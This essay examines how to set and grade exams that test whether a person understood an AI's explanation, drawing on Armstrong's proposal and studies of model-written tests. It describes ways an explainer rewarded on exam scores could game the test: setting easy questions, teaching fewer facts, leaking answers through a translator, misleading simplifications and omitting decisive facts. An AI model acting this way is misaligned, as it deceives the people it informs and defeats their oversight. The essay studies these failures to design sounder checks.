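# Who should write and grade the questions when a human is tested on an AI's explanation

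## The exam proposal and the parties in it

An AI system that has analysed a plan, a scientific finding or a piece of code has often worked out more about it than the person who must decide what to do next. One proposal for making the system's explanation honest and usable is to test the person who receives it. The AI explains, the person answers questions on the subject, and the AI earns reward (the score it is trained to increase) when the answers are right. The AI therefore earns less reward if its explanation misleads the person or is too hard for them to understand.

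The *explainer* is the AI that gives the explanation, and the *examinee* is the person who hears it and then answers questions. A *question setter* writes or selects the questions. A *grader* checks each answer against the *answer key*, the record of right answers. The term *examiner* covers both question setter and grader. One model could do every job except the examinee's, which would take fewer resources, but an explainer that sets and grades its own test would tend to get good results whether or not the examinee understood the explanation.

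The idea of judging a machine by what people can do after it has taught them is older than language models. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, trace it to Donald Michie, who in 1988 proposed the name "ultra-strong" for machine learning that improves human performance as well as the machine's own. They measure the effect of an explanation as a difference between two separate groups of people:

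*E_ex = τ_ex − τ_h*

Here *τ_ex* is the mean score of people who studied the machine's explanation, and *τ_h* is the mean score of people who studied only examples. Both groups answer questions about fresh cases. If people with the explanation average 70% and people without it average 62%, only the 8-point difference is credited to the explanation. *Understanding Understanding* (Leyton-Brown and Shoham, 2024) applies a similar test to understanding in general, human or machine. The test has a fixed range of questions and a passing grade, and it allows some wrong answers and some "I don't know" answers but no ridiculous ones.

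### True statements that do not inform

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong (2017), in *True understanding comes from passing exams*, turned this kind of measure into an incentive. He did not think it especially hard, in concept, to get a true statement out of an AI by having it report some formal property of its model of the world. But the statement may mislead the person who reads it. An AI could report truthfully that a strategy will lower the incidence of cancer and leave out that the strategy works by killing everyone. The statement may also be incomprehensible, like Armstrong's mock finding that links the ratios of certain proteins to the electronegativity in the Earth's orbit. The two faults can occur together. If the programmers have a good formal definition of "humans have cancer" and none of "humans are still alive", they can learn that cancer will disappear but have no way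 to find out whether anybody survives.

Human biases make the problem worse. Armstrong wondered whether an AI should allow for a listener's optimism, for example by giving inaccurate information that leaves the listener with a more accurate picture. Rewarding the AI for the examinee's correct answers favors doing so, because a strictly false simplification earns full reward if it leads the examinee to the right answers. The exam therefore doesn't ensure that every sentence in the explanation is true.

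He claimed only that passing exams was a necessary part of true understanding, and said he would be curious to know what a better understanding consisted of if the person couldn't answer any new questions. Whether passing is also sufficient depends on the exam, and most of his design addresses that question.

### Approving an answer and understanding it

Lumbroso (2026) points out in *Cybernetic and Epistemic* that a person who understands nothing about an output can satisfy any oversight rule that asks only for approval or rejection. Asking people whether they accept the AI's report would therefore be easier than giving them an exam, but it wouldn't show that they understood the report. In his example, a coding agent has to reconcile two conflicting versions of some code and reports that it kept the newer one. A supervisor can approve that sentence at a glance. Suppose the agent's reason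 was that the older version still referred to a service that no longer exists. A supervisor would have to understand that reason to say what the agent should have done if the service were still running, so asking this question is already a small exam.

Rewarding approval is also risky. Lumbroso cites a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more willing to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct.

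Some measurements of the gap come from programming. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 students build a small web game, either with an agent that edited their code directly or with a chatbot that gave only generic snippets. The students then answered unannounced questions about their own code. Those who used the agent had completed the task more accurately but understood their code less. Six of the agent users let its edits through automatically, and seven accepted changes file by file. Both groups had in some sense approved the code, but the first averaged 0.615 on the questions and the second 0.777. The second group had also done better on a background quiz (0.714 against 0.603), so more careful reviewing may not explain the whole difference.

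Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) found a gap in the same direction in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*. Their 35 participants looked for planted errors and, on average, found 11% more of them and worked 20% faster in code they had written themselves than in code they had generated by prompting.

People's own sense of whether they understand is somewhat informative, since it correlated with the scores in the student experiment, but it is an unreliable basis for a reward. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) surveyed software practitioners and found that 73.0% believed they fully understood what their AI agent does, but it did not test their understanding. An AI rewarded for such ratings could raise them by making people feel that they understand. Ratings by other AIs have a similar weakness. Ai and colleagues had several language models work together on explanations of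 how to find a fault in a circuit, and AI judges generally scored these above explanations that a single model wrote when prompted directly. But in a trial with 144 people, those who read the jointly written explanations did no better than those who taught themselves.

AI help can raise scores as well as lower them. The review *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial by Shen and Tamkin in which engineers who learned a programming library with AI help scored 17% lower on a later quiz. It also describes a trial by Contractor and Reyes in which access to an assistant raised unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations. Those gains went mainly to people who had the assistant explain concepts. They chose to use it that way, so the explanations may not be the cause, but a reward for exam results would be meant to encourage this kind of use.

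### Armstrong's exam, step by step

In an earlier post, Armstrong started from a simpler setup in which one AI can send facts to another only through a human. If the facts arrive intact, perhaps the human understood them. He saw at once that this fails, since a courier can deliver a letter in a language they cannot read, and the receiving AI might reconstruct the message by probing the human at length. So he limited the channel to a single yes or no and added rules, which the example of a proposed dam will illustrate.

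Before anyone studies the dam, two AIs hold the same probability distribution *P* over what will happen in the valley if the dam is built. One will be the explainer and the other the *translator*, whose job comes later. The exam questions will come from a *question pool* of *N* yes/no questions about the valley, and neither AI chooses what goes into the pool.

*N* has to be very large. With a short list the explainer could teach to the test and have the examinee memorise a few meaningless answers. Nobody can sit a million questions, but nobody needs to: one question, drawn at random after the explanation, puts the examinee's grasp of the whole pool at stake. Say the pool consists of 100 questions, each paired with its negation, and the examinee has memorised 80 answers. They know the answer to 80% of the possible draws and guess the rest, for an expected score of 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 90%.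 With a million pairs the same 80 answers bring the expected score to 50.004%. Human memory is a weak enough store that some method for working out the answers becomes the easier thing to teach. (A compact memorised code, which one reader of the post soon suggested, is a harder case than a list.)

The pool includes every question's negation so that always answering "no" is right exactly half the time. If 99% of the right answers were "no", the explainer could say nothing about the dam, tell the examinee always to answer "no", and collect its reward 99 times in 100.

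Each question must also be close to 50-50 under *P*, so that a little new evidence could shift it either way. This stops the explainer from earning reward for what the two AIs took to be obvious before the study began. It also limits what the translator could give away.

The explainer then receives the evidence, perhaps a survey of the valley's groundwater, and updates *P* to a new distribution *P′*. It talks with the examinee to try to convey *P′*. It may not know the question in advance or advise the examinee once the question is revealed. If either were allowed, it could supply that one answer without explaining the rest of the subject.

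A question is then drawn from the pool, and a translator rewords it for the examinee. The questions are formal, such as "is variable 4,118 above 0.62 in year ten, given construction?", which the examinee can't understand. The translator turns this into "ten years after the dam goes up, will the wells in the lower valley hold less water than they do today?" Armstrong compares the translator to an invigilator who clarifies the wording of an exam paper. The translator knows only *P* and never learns *P′*, because an invigilator who knew the answer and wanted the student to pass could simply tell them. The translator also never sees, hears or interacts with the examinee, because an invigilator who chatted with the student for long enough could work out what the teacher had said, infer the answer and pass it back.

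The 50-50 rule also limits how useful a hint would be if the translator slipped one into its wording anyway. The translator has only *P* to go on. If *P* gives a question a 55% chance of "yes" and is well calibrated, a hint towards "yes" will be right about 55 times in 100. Such hints become less useful as the questions in the pool get closer to 50%.

The examinee answers yes or no, and both AIs are rewarded if the answer is right. Holding the exam after every conversation would be tedious, so Armstrong holds it by surprise with some small probability ε; in an earlier post he suggested roughly one time in a thousand. The explainer cannot tell which conversations will be followed by an exam, so it cannot save its honest explanations for those. People also respond to advance warning. Oertel and colleagues kept their comprehension test secret during the programming phase so that participants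 would not study the code more than usual. An examinee who expects an exam may likewise pass by working harder, which makes the result weaker evidence about the explanation.

These rules do not cover manipulation or the examinee's prior beliefs. Armstrong assumes that the explainer cannot "hack" the human by some means other than explaining, but nothing in the exam ensures this. Prior beliefs matter because a question that is 50-50 for the AIs may not be 50-50 for a farmer who has drawn water in the valley for forty years. She might score 65% with no explanation, or 40% if the local wisdom is wrong. Armstrong's design lacks the control group used in Michie's tradition, which answers the same questions without the explanation and would show how much of her score is due to the explainer.

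Armstrong's translator may also be less necessary than it seems. Another reader found it hard to think of a subject where a machine could generate questions that people would understand only after rewording. For code reviews and most plans, the question setter can write in plain language from the start, so no translator is needed. Armstrong's requirements for the translator, that it know nothing of the explanation and have no dealings with the examinee, then apply to the question setter.

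### Three kinds of independence

It would be easy to read the translator as a check on the explainer, and in terms of interests it is nothing of the kind. Armstrong gives both AIs the same motive, to have the examinee choose the correct answer. The translator resembles an invigilator on a bonus for every pass who happens not to have attended the course. All the protection comes from its ignorance. If a transcript of the explanation turned up in storage that both models can read, or the two picked up a shared habit of wording in training, both would earn more by using it, and training would reinforce the leak. (Armstrong did float, in reply to a comment, a third AI with an interest in the examinee's mistakes.)

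An examiner can be independent in three respects, so it helps to ask which one is meant. *Independence of information* means the examiner has not seen what the explainer said and the explainer has not seen the questions. *Independence of incentive* means the examiner gains nothing when the examinee passes. *Independence of origin* means the examiner and explainer do not share weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), training data or a developer. An examiner can have any one of these without the others.

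A commenter on Armstrong's post suggested making the translator by "rolling back" a copy of the explainer to the moment before it processed the new evidence. That copy has independence of information, since it has *P* but not *P′*, but it is the same model and receives the same reward. If the explainer confuses two rivers with similar names, the copy will probably confuse them too, and its question will match the mistake in the explanation. Errors that two models both make without coordinating are *shared blind spots*, and the copy's ignorance of the explanation does not prevent them.

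Suppose instead that a developer asks a second copy of the explainer to read the explanation and write ten questions about it, with no reward tied to anyone's result. The copy's incentives are independent, but it shares the explainer's blind spots. Because it has read the explanation, it will also tend to ask about what the explanation covered and skip what it left out.

A regulator might buy its question setter from a rival company that trained it on different data, so that its origin is independent. That independence will not keep the questions hard if the contract pays the vendor for each candidate who passes, the vendor tunes the model to raise that number, and somebody forwards the explainer's transcript to the model for context.

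Real set-ups tend to keep the parties separate in some respects but not others. Balepur and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to help the students program, GPT-5.2 to fill in the researchers' question templates from each student's finished code, and Gemini 3.1 Pro to mark the code against a list of criteria that the students could not see. No model was rewarded for a student's score, so incentives were not a problem. The assistant could not see the questions, but the model that completed them had to read code that the assistant had often written. The first two models come from OpenAI and the marker from Google. This was adequate for an experiment in which nobody was trying to cheat. If the assistant's reward had depended on the students' scores, the researchers would have had more to worry about, starting with how well the assistant could guess the twelve fixed question templates.

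### Whether to trust the explainer in the first place

The first objection to the proposal came from a commenter on LessWrong, the forum where Armstrong had posted it. The commenter argued that if you don't trust the AI, nothing ensures that its explanation or the questions match reality. It could pick something easy to explain, and the human would then answer every question about it correctly. If you do trust the AI, the second AI is unnecessary, because the explainer can quiz the person itself, as any teacher does.

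Armstrong replied that he was trying to say what trustworthiness *means*. On his account, an AI's answer is truthful, or at least correctly informative, if the human can afterwards answer questions about the subject reasonably well. He added that the questions are fixed and neither AI chooses them, so the explainer cannot switch to an easy topic. He partly conceded the other half, agreeing that the second AI is unnecessary where people can readily understand the questions as they stand.

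The reply deals well with the choice of topic. It also shows that the dilemma leaves out the most relevant case, an AI that does what earns reward and is neither friendly nor hostile to the listener. Letting such an AI quiz its own listener would be a mistake, because it would learn to set easy questions. Basing its reward on someone else's questions might work.

The half about reality is harder to dismiss, and it depends on a detail in the reply. Armstrong wanted to reward the two AIs when the human's answer is accurate, "or at least accurate-according-to-the-first-AI's-estimate". These are different exams, because the first AI's estimate can be wrong. Suppose the explainer misreads the groundwater survey, concludes that the wells will fill, and explains this well. The examinee answers that the wells will not run lower, and an answer key taken from *P′* marks the answer as correct, even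 though the valley then dries up. This exam measures whether the examinee has picked up the explainer's belief, which is worth knowing, but not whether the belief is true. Only an answer key from outside the explainer can test whether the answers are true of the valley, and only for the questions that the key covers.

The commenter found the longer version of the proposal clearer and potentially useful, but raised two further limits. The first is that the AIs need a common prior and must differ only by a known piece of evidence. Rolling back a copy achieves this in simple cases, but if the explainer processed the evidence before some other update that belongs in the prior, the copy would have to return to a state that never existed. Armstrong thought this was the smaller worry. He conceded outright the second limit, which is that nobody had said how to choose the questions. A procedure that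 sweeps systematically through the AI's model of the world will mostly produce questions about differences that no human cares about, so a person could understand everything that matters about the dam and still fail. More alarmingly, a person could pass by answering questions about river temperatures without ever having heard that the dam will flood a village.

Armstrong took this up four months later in *Understanding the important facts* (2017). He wrote that his reward covers many variables that are pointless from a human point of view, and that it treats air pressure in Antarctica the same way as the presence of free human beings. His remedy begins with short statements that would improve a person's understanding. A person understands the important facts about a possible world if no such statement would radically change how good they judge that world to be. For example, they have not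 understood if learning that everyone there is under the influence of brain slugs would overturn their judgment. He then saw that a true fact can be presented in the worst possible light, so he amended the test to allow a statement to overturn the judgment if further true information would restore it, such as the fact that brain slugs are a popular kind of hat.

The amended test is hard to run because someone has to search for the statement that would change the listener's mind, and the explainer is a poor choice for that search if it is rewarded more when nothing is found. But the test sensibly defines importance by what would change this particular listener's verdict, which sampling variables from the AI's own model doesn't show.

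## Choosing who writes the questions, and from what material

Armstrong's exam starts from an existing pool of questions. The explainer, a separate model, or people could write the questions for such an exam. What the question writer has read matters as much as who the writer is, because a writer who has read only the explanation tends not to ask about what it left out.

### The explainer, a separate model or people

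| Question setter | What it knows | What it gains from a pass | Cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explainer | The subject in detail, and everything it told the examinee | Reward, if its training depends on the score | Very low | Easy questions, and questions that repeat its own mistakes |
| Separate model | The plan or code, if someone supplies it | Nothing, unless its developer ties its reward to the results | Low | Questions on whatever is easy to quiz, and wrong answers in the key |
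| People | What the decision is for and what would change it, but often less of the technical detail | Usually nothing, though a team that needs a sign-off may want passes | High | Too few questions, ambiguous wording, gaps where the setters don't know the subject |

Despite its conflict of interest, the explainer has advantages as the question writer. It has worked through the whole plan for the dam, so it can identify the subtle parts. Suppose the spillway opens at one water level in the wet season and a lower one in the dry season. Someone who skims the plan will pick up one figure and assume it holds all year. An explainer that has compared the two seasons can write a question that catches this mistake, along with the tempting wrong answer. A second model would have to redo much of the analysis to find the same spot, and a person might never find it. The explainer can also ask about the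 parts the examinee struggled with in conversation.

All this makes the explainer a good source of practice questions, as long as no reward depends on the answers. If the explainer's reward does depend on them, it can use its grasp of the subject to avoid questions about the subtle parts.

A separate model that hasn't seen the explanation can read the plan and write two hundred questions in a few minutes. If an auditor dislikes them, a different model can write two hundred more. But the model may have no information about why this examinee needs to understand this dam, so it may write as many questions about the colour of the access road as about the height of the wall.

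People know what they will use the answers for. A resident of the valley will ask whether her house will stay dry, and she doesn't need a formal definition of "important" to do so. But people who understood the plan well enough to write a thorough exam on it would have less need of an explainer, so human question writers are weakest on the subjects where an explanation is most useful. Their questions are also slow and expensive to produce, and if an organisation reuses a short list of them, the explainer will soon be able to predict what will be on the test.

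### Questions from the explanation and questions from the plan

Suppose the plan for the dam contains 20 facts that matter to the decision. The explainer covers 12 of them and the examinee remembers 11. With the same knowledge, the examinee would score 11/12, or 92%, on an exam with one question on each fact in the explanation, but 11/20, or 55%, on an exam with one question on each fact in the plan.

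The 92% fairly measures how well the explainer taught what it chose to teach, but it is a bad basis for a reward because the explainer can raise it by teaching less. If the explainer teaches only the six easiest facts and the examinee remembers them, the examinee scores 100% on the exam on the explanation and 30% on the exam on the plan.

Guessing hides part of this gap. If every question is yes/no and the examinee flips a coin for the nine facts she doesn't know, she will get 4.5 of them right on average. Her expected score on the plan rises to 15.5/20, or about 78%. Whoever reads the results can undo the effect of guessing on average:

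*share known = (score − 0.5) / 0.5 = (0.775 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.55*

The correction works for a large group but not for one person taking the test once. If the pass mark is 16 out of 20, she passes when at least five of her nine guesses are correct, which happens half the time. With four options per question instead of two, her expected score falls to 66% and her chance of passing to about 5%.

A setter who works only from the plan won't ask about anything the engineers forgot to include, such as fish. With code, the setter can run the program to check, for example, what a function returns when the list is empty, without relying on anyone's description. The setter can't run a plan for something that doesn't exist yet, so they need material from outside the plan, such as an independent survey or a conversation with people who fish in the river.

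### How people fill the gaps

The coin flips rely on an examinee knowing when she lacks a fact. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*. They showed 200 people four kinds of explanation of models that predict disease risk, such as a chart of how much weight a model gives each health measurement. For each explanation, participants judged two statements as "true", "false" or "cannot infer from the explanation". The explanation gave enough information to judge only one of them, so the correct answer for the other was always "cannot infer".

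On the settled statements, accuracy ranged from 50% to 85% across the kinds of explanation. On the open statements, the best figure was 39%, hardly better than guessing among the three answers. People who did better on the settled statements did not do significantly better on the open ones, so questions about what the explainer said cannot replace questions about what it left out. Participants' confidence was not a reliable sign of accuracy either, since for two of the four kinds of explanation, those who drew an unsupported conclusion were significantly more confident than those who saw that they couldn't draw one.

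In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) then asked whether people can learn to notice the gaps. They first interviewed nine people about a model that scores applications for a higher credit limit. One explanation was a set of curves showing how the score would change if a single factor changed. All nine tried to use the curves to work out which factors had mattered most to the current score, though the curves don't show this.

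In the main experiment, 316 people saw either these curves or a chart of how much each factor had contributed to an applicant's score. One group saw the explanation alone. Another could question a chatbot that pointed out when a question went beyond the explanation, and a third had a chatbot that also gave a further explanation to answer such questions. Everyone then took a ten-question test without the chatbot. The right answer to six of the questions was "cannot tell from this explanation".

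Among those who saw the chart, overall accuracy was 49.3% with the explanation alone, 61.5% with the limited chatbot and 76.0% with the full one. Accuracy on the four answerable questions was 67.6%, 79.2% and 80.4%, so accuracy on the other six works out to about 37%, 50% and 73%.

The gain is large, but the test has a weakness that Armstrong's rule about negated questions would have caught. Someone who ticked "cannot tell" ten times would have scored 60%, more than the average for people who saw only the explanation. The chatbot users probably learned more than to tick "cannot tell", since they also improved on the answerable questions. But the researchers had given the chatbot common misreadings from their interviews, and the test covered the same kinds of question, so some of the improvement may come from teaching to the test.

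These results suggest that 78% may be too high for the dam. A listener who has heard nothing about flooding may well conclude that nothing will flood. Suppose she assumes the best about the nine facts she lacks and is right about only three. She then scores 14 out of 20, or 70%, which is lower than the 78% she would expect from flipping a coin on those nine questions.

An exam on the plan can also offer "I don't know" as an answer, as Leyton-Brown and Shoham's test of understanding does. On a yes/no question, half a point is a sensible score for that answer. The examinee who admits to nine gaps then scores 15.5, which equals the coin-flipper's average but doesn't depend on luck, and the explainer can still earn another half point for each fact it gets across. Full credit would be a mistake, because an explainer could then earn the maximum by explaining nothing and telling the examinee to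 answer "I don't know" to every question.

### Models that write their own tests

Several studies have tested models on questions the models wrote themselves. Because the examinees are models rather than people, the results are evidence about the questions, and only indirectly about what a person would learn from an explanation.

In *Explain-Query-Test*, Asgari Taghanaki and Monteiro (2025) had the same model explain a concept, write multiple-choice questions from its explanation, and then answer them without seeing the explanation. They tested five models this way on 20 concepts from each of the 14 subject areas in MMLU-Pro, a widely used set of exam questions for language models. In biology and psychology, the models had done well on MMLU-Pro but did markedly worse on questions drawn from their own explanations. Evidently, the questions a model writes are not always easy for it to answer,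 at least when it isn't rewarded for answering correctly.

The meaning of a score on such an exam is much less clear. A low score may come from a poor explanation, a badly written question or weak reasoning at the end, as Asgari Taghanaki and Monteiro acknowledge. They suggest that the method could rank models without an outside test, but the scores correlated with MMLU-Pro at only 0.361, so each set of scores accounts for about 13% of the variation in the other. A high score shows only that the model is consistent, which it can be while repeating the same mistake at every step.

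Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SILENCER*, measured how much a model gains from writing its own test. Tests differ in difficulty, so they divided each model's score by the average score of a group of reference models on the same test. The model's self-bias is this ratio on its own test minus the same ratio on a test that people wrote:

*B = s_own / r_own − s_human / r_human*

Here *s* is the model's score and *r* is the reference average. If a model scores 66% on its own test where the others average 60%, and 60% on the human-written test where they also average 60%, its self-bias is 1.10 − 1.00, or 0.10. Yuan and colleagues found an average self-bias over seven models of 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding.

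They then estimated how much of the bias came from the answer key, the choice of topics and the wording. Wrong answers in the key accounted for 67% of the bias in mathematics and 80% in language understanding, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes from the key when it takes the test. Topics that suited the model contributed less, and familiar wording contributed least.

Each of these could help a human examinee whose explainer has written the exam. She may repeat an error from the explanation and be marked correct because the answer key contains the same error. The explainer may also ask about what it explains best, in phrases she has just heard. Yuan and colleagues didn't test people, so their figures don't show how large that advantage would be.

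The proposed remedy was to have several models write questions, reword each other's and compare answers before settling the answer key, and then to pool the questions. Across three tasks and two ways of generating questions, average self-bias fell from 0.113 to 0.009. In mathematics, most of the reduction came from pooling. Correcting individual questions lowered the bias from 0.12 to 0.10, and pooling the corrected questions lowered it to 0.02. The procedure used about 30% more tokens (the units of text by which providers charge), a small added expense for an exam that matters. It relies on the models making different mistakes, which related models may not do.

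Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyLLM*, got messier results from a test of how well models understand American and Chinese public policy. GPT-4o, Claude-4-Sonnet and Qwen-3 each wrote a set of questions with wrong options to choose from. Seven models, including these three, then took each set, as well as sets from each pair of setters and from all three together. Some of the scores, in percent, were:

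| Examinee | GPT-4o's questions | Claude-4-Sonnet's questions | Qwen-3's questions | All three setters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82 | 71 | 85 | 75 |
| Claude-4-Sonnet | 49 | 69 | 89 | 84 |
| Qwen-3 | 88 | 86 | 92 | 89 |
| Llama-4 | 88 | 84 | 89 | 82 |

Bao and colleagues compare how each model that wrote questions scored on its own questions and on the joint set. GPT-4o scored 7 points higher on its own questions and Qwen-3 scored 3 points higher, which they attribute to familiarity. Claude-4-Sonnet scored 15 points lower on its own, which they call self-strictness. Much of this seems to reflect how hard each model's questions were. All seven models did better on Qwen-3's questions than on the joint set, and six of the seven did worse on Claude-4-Sonnet's. GPT-4o did better on Qwen-3's questions than on its own. Llama-4, which wrote no questions, scored 6 points higher on GPT-4o's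 questions than on the joint set, almost the same gain as GPT-4o's.

The analysis is better evidence that the choice of question writer can change which models rank highest. Claude-4-Sonnet ranks second of the seven models on the joint set and last on GPT-4o's questions. That drop accounts for most of the disagreement between the two rankings, which correlate at only 0.34.

Leaving out one setter at a time is a useful check on this. When Bao and colleagues dropped Qwen-3, the ranking changed little (a correlation of 0.90 with the joint set), but it changed considerably when they dropped GPT-4o (0.61). An auditor could do the same with a human exam and look closely at any setter whose removal turns many passes into fails.

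Bao and colleagues' conclusion that pooling averages out the extremes is harder to accept. Llama-4 scored lower on the joint set than on any single setter's questions, and an average can't be lower than every score that goes into it. Without GPT-4o's questions, Claude-4-Sonnet scored 52, although it scored 69 and 89 on the sets the other two setters wrote alone. Perhaps wrong options from several models are harder to rule out than those from one. Some of the differences may also be noise, since Bao and colleagues don't say how many questions each set contained.

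### Whether people write better questions than models

To find out whether people or models write better questions for a human exam, researchers could give the same people both kinds and compare the questions' difficulty and discrimination. *Difficulty* is the share of examinees who get a question right. *Discrimination* is how much more often those who know the subject get it right than those who don't. If 80% of the residents who heard a good explanation answer a question correctly and 50% of the others do, the question separates the groups by 30 percentage points. Whoever wrote it, a question that 95% of both groups get right is no use for judging the explanation.

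Studies of model-written tests come close to this comparison but don't make it. The average correlation between scores on model-written and human-written tests was 0.655 before Yuan and colleagues applied their corrections and 0.833 afterwards. Model-written questions can therefore rank examinees in roughly the same order as human-written ones, but the examinees were again models.

Bao and colleagues gave their questions to 12 university students, who answered with and without access to the policy documents. Models had drafted the recall questions, while doctoral researchers led the writing of the understanding and application questions. The documents helped a great deal with recall but made little difference on the understanding questions.

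This doesn't settle who writes better questions, because there were 12 students and the kind of question changed along with the writer. But it raises a concern about both kinds. A model's recall question may mostly measure whether the examinee has the text to hand. People may answer an expert's understanding question from general knowledge, or be unable to answer it even with the text, and either way it wouldn't be much use for judging an explanation.

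Experts also write flawed questions. One application question in *PolicyLLM* describes a $2 million disaster-relief project with an 80% federal share and a 1.91% cost increase, and asks how much the local government pays. The answer key gives $7,640, which is the local share of the increase. A careful reader could just as reasonably answer $407,640, the local share of the whole project, and be marked wrong.

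Four outside experts reviewed 120 of Bao and colleagues' questions and confirmed 96.1% of the answers. At that rate, a 20-question exam is more likely than not to include at least one answer that an expert would dispute. In Yuan and colleagues' study, another AI model judged 87.7% of the models' answer keys correct, which would mean two or three wrong answers in every 20. The subjects and judges differ, so the two figures are only roughly comparable.

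Writing good questions takes more effort than most organisations will put in for every explanation. Before their 200-person study, Xuan and colleagues consulted an expert on the survey's statements and tested the survey on 12 fellow researchers and 15 members of the public. Shen and Tamkin wrote a quiz for their trial with engineers learning a programming library. Researchers can do this for one experiment, but a company that has to explain forty code changes a day would need a model to write at least some of the questions.

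### Whether the questions matter to the person

A random sample of sound questions can still leave out the most important fact. Suppose one of the 20 facts about the dam is that the reservoir will flood a village. An exam of five questions drawn at random will ask about the village only one time in four. If the explainer never mentions it, the expected score falls by at most 5 percentage points, or half that if the examinee guesses. An explainer that can use the same minute to teach two facts about concrete will score higher by leaving the village out.

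Armstrong conceded this objection when a commenter raised it. One suggestion in the discussion of *True understanding comes from passing exams* was to have a third AI write the questions. It would earn reward when a question looked close to 50-50 to the translator, the explainer could answer it, and the examinee got it wrong. The suggestion was described as "probably not quite right", since the questions should be hard but not impossible. It also doesn't answer the commenter's objection, because the easiest way to make a person fail is to ask about something obscure. The third AI might earn a lot of reward by asking about river temperatures and never ask about the village.

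Armstrong's later test is that no short true statement should radically change the person's verdict. This supplies what the third AI's reward lacks. The restriction to *short* statements is sensible because the explainer can hardly claim there was no time to include a single sentence that would have changed the listener's mind about the dam.

A version of this test can be done without any AI. After the exam, someone who knows the plan reads the examinee the eight facts that the explainer left out, one at a time, and asks after each whether she still supports the dam. Suppose seven make no difference, but she changes her mind when she hears about the village. Every version of the exam should then include a question about the village. Doing this with every examinee would take longer than the exam, but a dozen interviews could show which facts every version should cover.

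The answers will depend on who is asked. A building contractor might hear about the village and still support the dam, but a change in the payment schedule might turn him against it. Someone therefore has to decide which listeners count, and there is no agreed threshold for a "radical" change of verdict. Someone also has to know about the village to mention it. These are reasons for people to choose the topics, and for more than one kind of person to take part.

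### Dividing the work

The candidates' strengths combine fairly well if people set the topics and their weights, a model drafts the questions, and people check a sample of the drafts.

The people who set the topics can work from outcomes, such as who has to move, what the dam will cost and what happens if it fails, and leave the engineering to others. They should also decide how many marks each topic carries before the model writes anything, because otherwise the easiest questions to write will tend to crowd out the rest. In the test that Bao and colleagues built, about 7,800 of the 21,000 questions ask the examinee to recall dates, articles, numbers and similar details, while only 256 ask what someone should do in a particular situation.

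Weighting the facts can change scores greatly. Suppose people pick four of the 20 facts about the dam as critical and give them half the marks, with the other 16 sharing the rest. Two examinees each know 11 facts, so both would get 55% on an unweighted exam (leaving guessing aside). On the weighted exam, one who knows all four critical facts and seven others scores 72%, while one who knows 11 facts but none of the critical ones scores 34%. An explainer rewarded on the weighted exam can no longer make up for leaving out a critical fact about the village by teaching a minor one about the concrete.

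The model then reads the plan, but not the explanation, and drafts several questions on each topic, noting the passage that supports each answer. For code, the people can require the model to use a stricter question format, as Balepur and colleagues did with fixed templates.

The checkers should read every question on a critical fact and a random sample of the others. They should look for wrong answers and for questions that don't test the fact they were meant to test. A model asked to cover who has to move may write "In what year does the relocation begin?", which is accurate and on topic, but which someone could answer without knowing that anyone is losing a home. A sample with no faults is also weaker evidence than it seems, because if one question in ten is faulty, a checker who reads 30 at random will still find nothing wrong about 4% of the time.

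The explainer can also suggest topics to the setters by listing places where a reader might go wrong, such as the spillway that opens at different levels in different seasons. This gives it a few of the possible topics in advance, but it gains little by suggesting easy ones if someone else writes the questions and its suggestions carry only a small share of the marks.

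## Choosing a second model that does not repeat the first one's errors

If a separate model drafts the exam questions, it should catch things that the explainer misses. Suppose the engineers sized the dam's spillway from ten years of rainfall records, too short a period to include a severe storm. If both the explainer and the question setter miss this, neither the explanation nor the exam will address it, and the examinee will pass while believing that the dam can withstand any likely flood.

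### How often two models miss the same flaw

Suppose two models each miss a share *p* of the flaws in plans like this one. The chance that both miss a given flaw is

*P(both miss) = p² + ρp(1 − p)*

Here *ρ* is the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if one model's misses give no information about the other's, and 1 if the two always miss the same flaws. If their misses were uncorrelated, both models would miss a flaw with probability *p²*. The rest of the formula is the covariance, which is *ρ* times the variance of a yes/no event, *p*(1 − *p*).

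If each model misses 10% of flaws, both miss 1% of them when *ρ* is 0 and 5.5% when *ρ* is 0.5. The second model, the setter, is there to catch the flaws that the explainer misses. When *ρ* is 0.5, it misses 55% of those flaws too (5.5/10), so it catches only 45% of them, even though it catches 90% of flaws in general.

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, provides counts from which to estimate *ρ*. Claude Opus 4.6 had written 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. In one run, a fresh session of the same model found 56 of the 150 errors and GPT-5.4, from another developer, found 64. They had 35 in common, so 65 errors escaped both. The formula for unequal miss rates is

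*P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))*

With Song's counts, it gives a *ρ* of about 0.31. Unrelated reviewers with the same success rates would have missed about 54 of the same errors. The estimate is rough because it comes from one run reported in a single-author preprint. Song also matched findings to errors automatically, without checking the matches by hand, and could not verify the Claude reviews against raw output.

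### Seven degrees of separation

A developer can choose a question setter that is more or less closely related to the explainer. In the table, a *series* means closely related versions, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo. GPT-3.5 Turbo belongs to a different series from the same developer.

| Question setter | What this step removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Same conversation | Nothing | The explanation and all of the explainer's assumptions |
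| Same model, fresh context | The explanation and the conversation around it | All the model's knowledge, gaps and habits |
| Same model, different prompt | Habits that come from the instructions | The same weights |
| Different model of one series | Quirks of one version or size | Most of the training data and methods |
| Different series | More of the shared design and data | The developer's sources and preferences |
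| Different developer | One company's private data and training choices | Public web text, and perhaps text written by the other company's models |
| Different training data | Errors learned from common sources | Flaws that are hard for anyone to see |

Many companies are near the top of this table. According to Inc. Russia, the LeadDev AI Code Review Report 2026 found that 47% of 377 engineers and team leads work at companies where AI agents check code that the same systems wrote. Most respondents (82%) said people still check most or all AI-written code by hand, but 58% said reviewers understand only its general intent and not all the details.

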